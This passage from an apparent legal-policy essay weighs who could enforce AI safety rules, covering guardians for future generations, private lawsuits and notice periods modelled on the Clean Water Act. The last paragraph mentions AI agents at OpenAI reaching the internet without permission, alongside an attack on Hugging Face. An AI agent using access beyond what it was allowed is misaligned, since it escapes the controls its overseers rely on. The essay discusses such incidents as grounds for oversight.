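Complainants also need to know that something is wrong. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The public is unlikely to hear about a dangerous internal test any sooner. Some risks may not involve a violation. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules.

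### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

An irreversible catastrophe would also harm people born long afterwards, or prevent them from being born. Courts have sometimes let others represent people who do not exist yet. If a family trust benefits grandchildren who have not been born, a court can appoint a guardian to protect their share. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations.

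American federal courts have been much less receptive. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three executive orders that they said would increase fossil fuel pollution. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) reports that an appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 2 June 2026. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) explains that the court found their injuries too speculative to trace to the orders, and that it had no power to grant the relief they wanted. These plaintiffs were alive and could testify, so a guardian for people who might live in 2200 would have an even weaker claim under the same test.

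A legislature could create the post of guardian and define its powers. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews how public bodies plan for the long term and can make recommendations, but cannot force anyone to follow them. An AI guardian would need stronger powers, such as the power to see developers' safety tests and to ask a court to stop a developer.

Nobody can ask future people what they want, so the guardian would have to guess. They might want protection from a dangerous model, but they might also want the medicines that faster AI research could produce. Today's politicians can also remove whoever speaks for future people. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended five years later.

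### Should private people enforce AI safety rules?

The best reason to let private plaintiffs bring these cases is that governments are sometimes unwilling or unable to act. SB 53 relies on one elected official to seek penalties, and a federal investigation can end when a president's priorities change. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows that a public enforcer can miss violations. Private plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over documents that no official has asked for.

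Opponents of private enforcement point to California's experience before Proposition 64. In the early 2000s, one law firm sued many car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and offered to settle. The Pacific Legal Foundation, in *California’s Unfair Competition Law…is still unfair*, argues that even companies that won such cases suffered because going to court was so expensive. The foundation campaigns against regulation of business, but the voters who passed Proposition 64 evidently shared some of its concern.

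Frontier developers can afford lawyers more easily than small businesses can, but private enforcement could still make them less safe if they responded by writing less down. Lawyers may also choose the most lucrative cases, which rarely concern unlikely disasters. A private settlement can satisfy the plaintiff while keeping the evidence secret from everyone else. If several courts gave a developer conflicting orders about its tests, its engineers might spend more time on following those orders than on containment.

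A legislature could avoid some of these problems by copying parts of the Clean Water Act. It could let outsiders sue only large developers and only for a court order, and require them to notify the attorney general, who could take over the case. But it would have to shorten the Act's 60-day notice period. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An outsider who had somehow learned of this and given notice at once could not have sued until late July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over.
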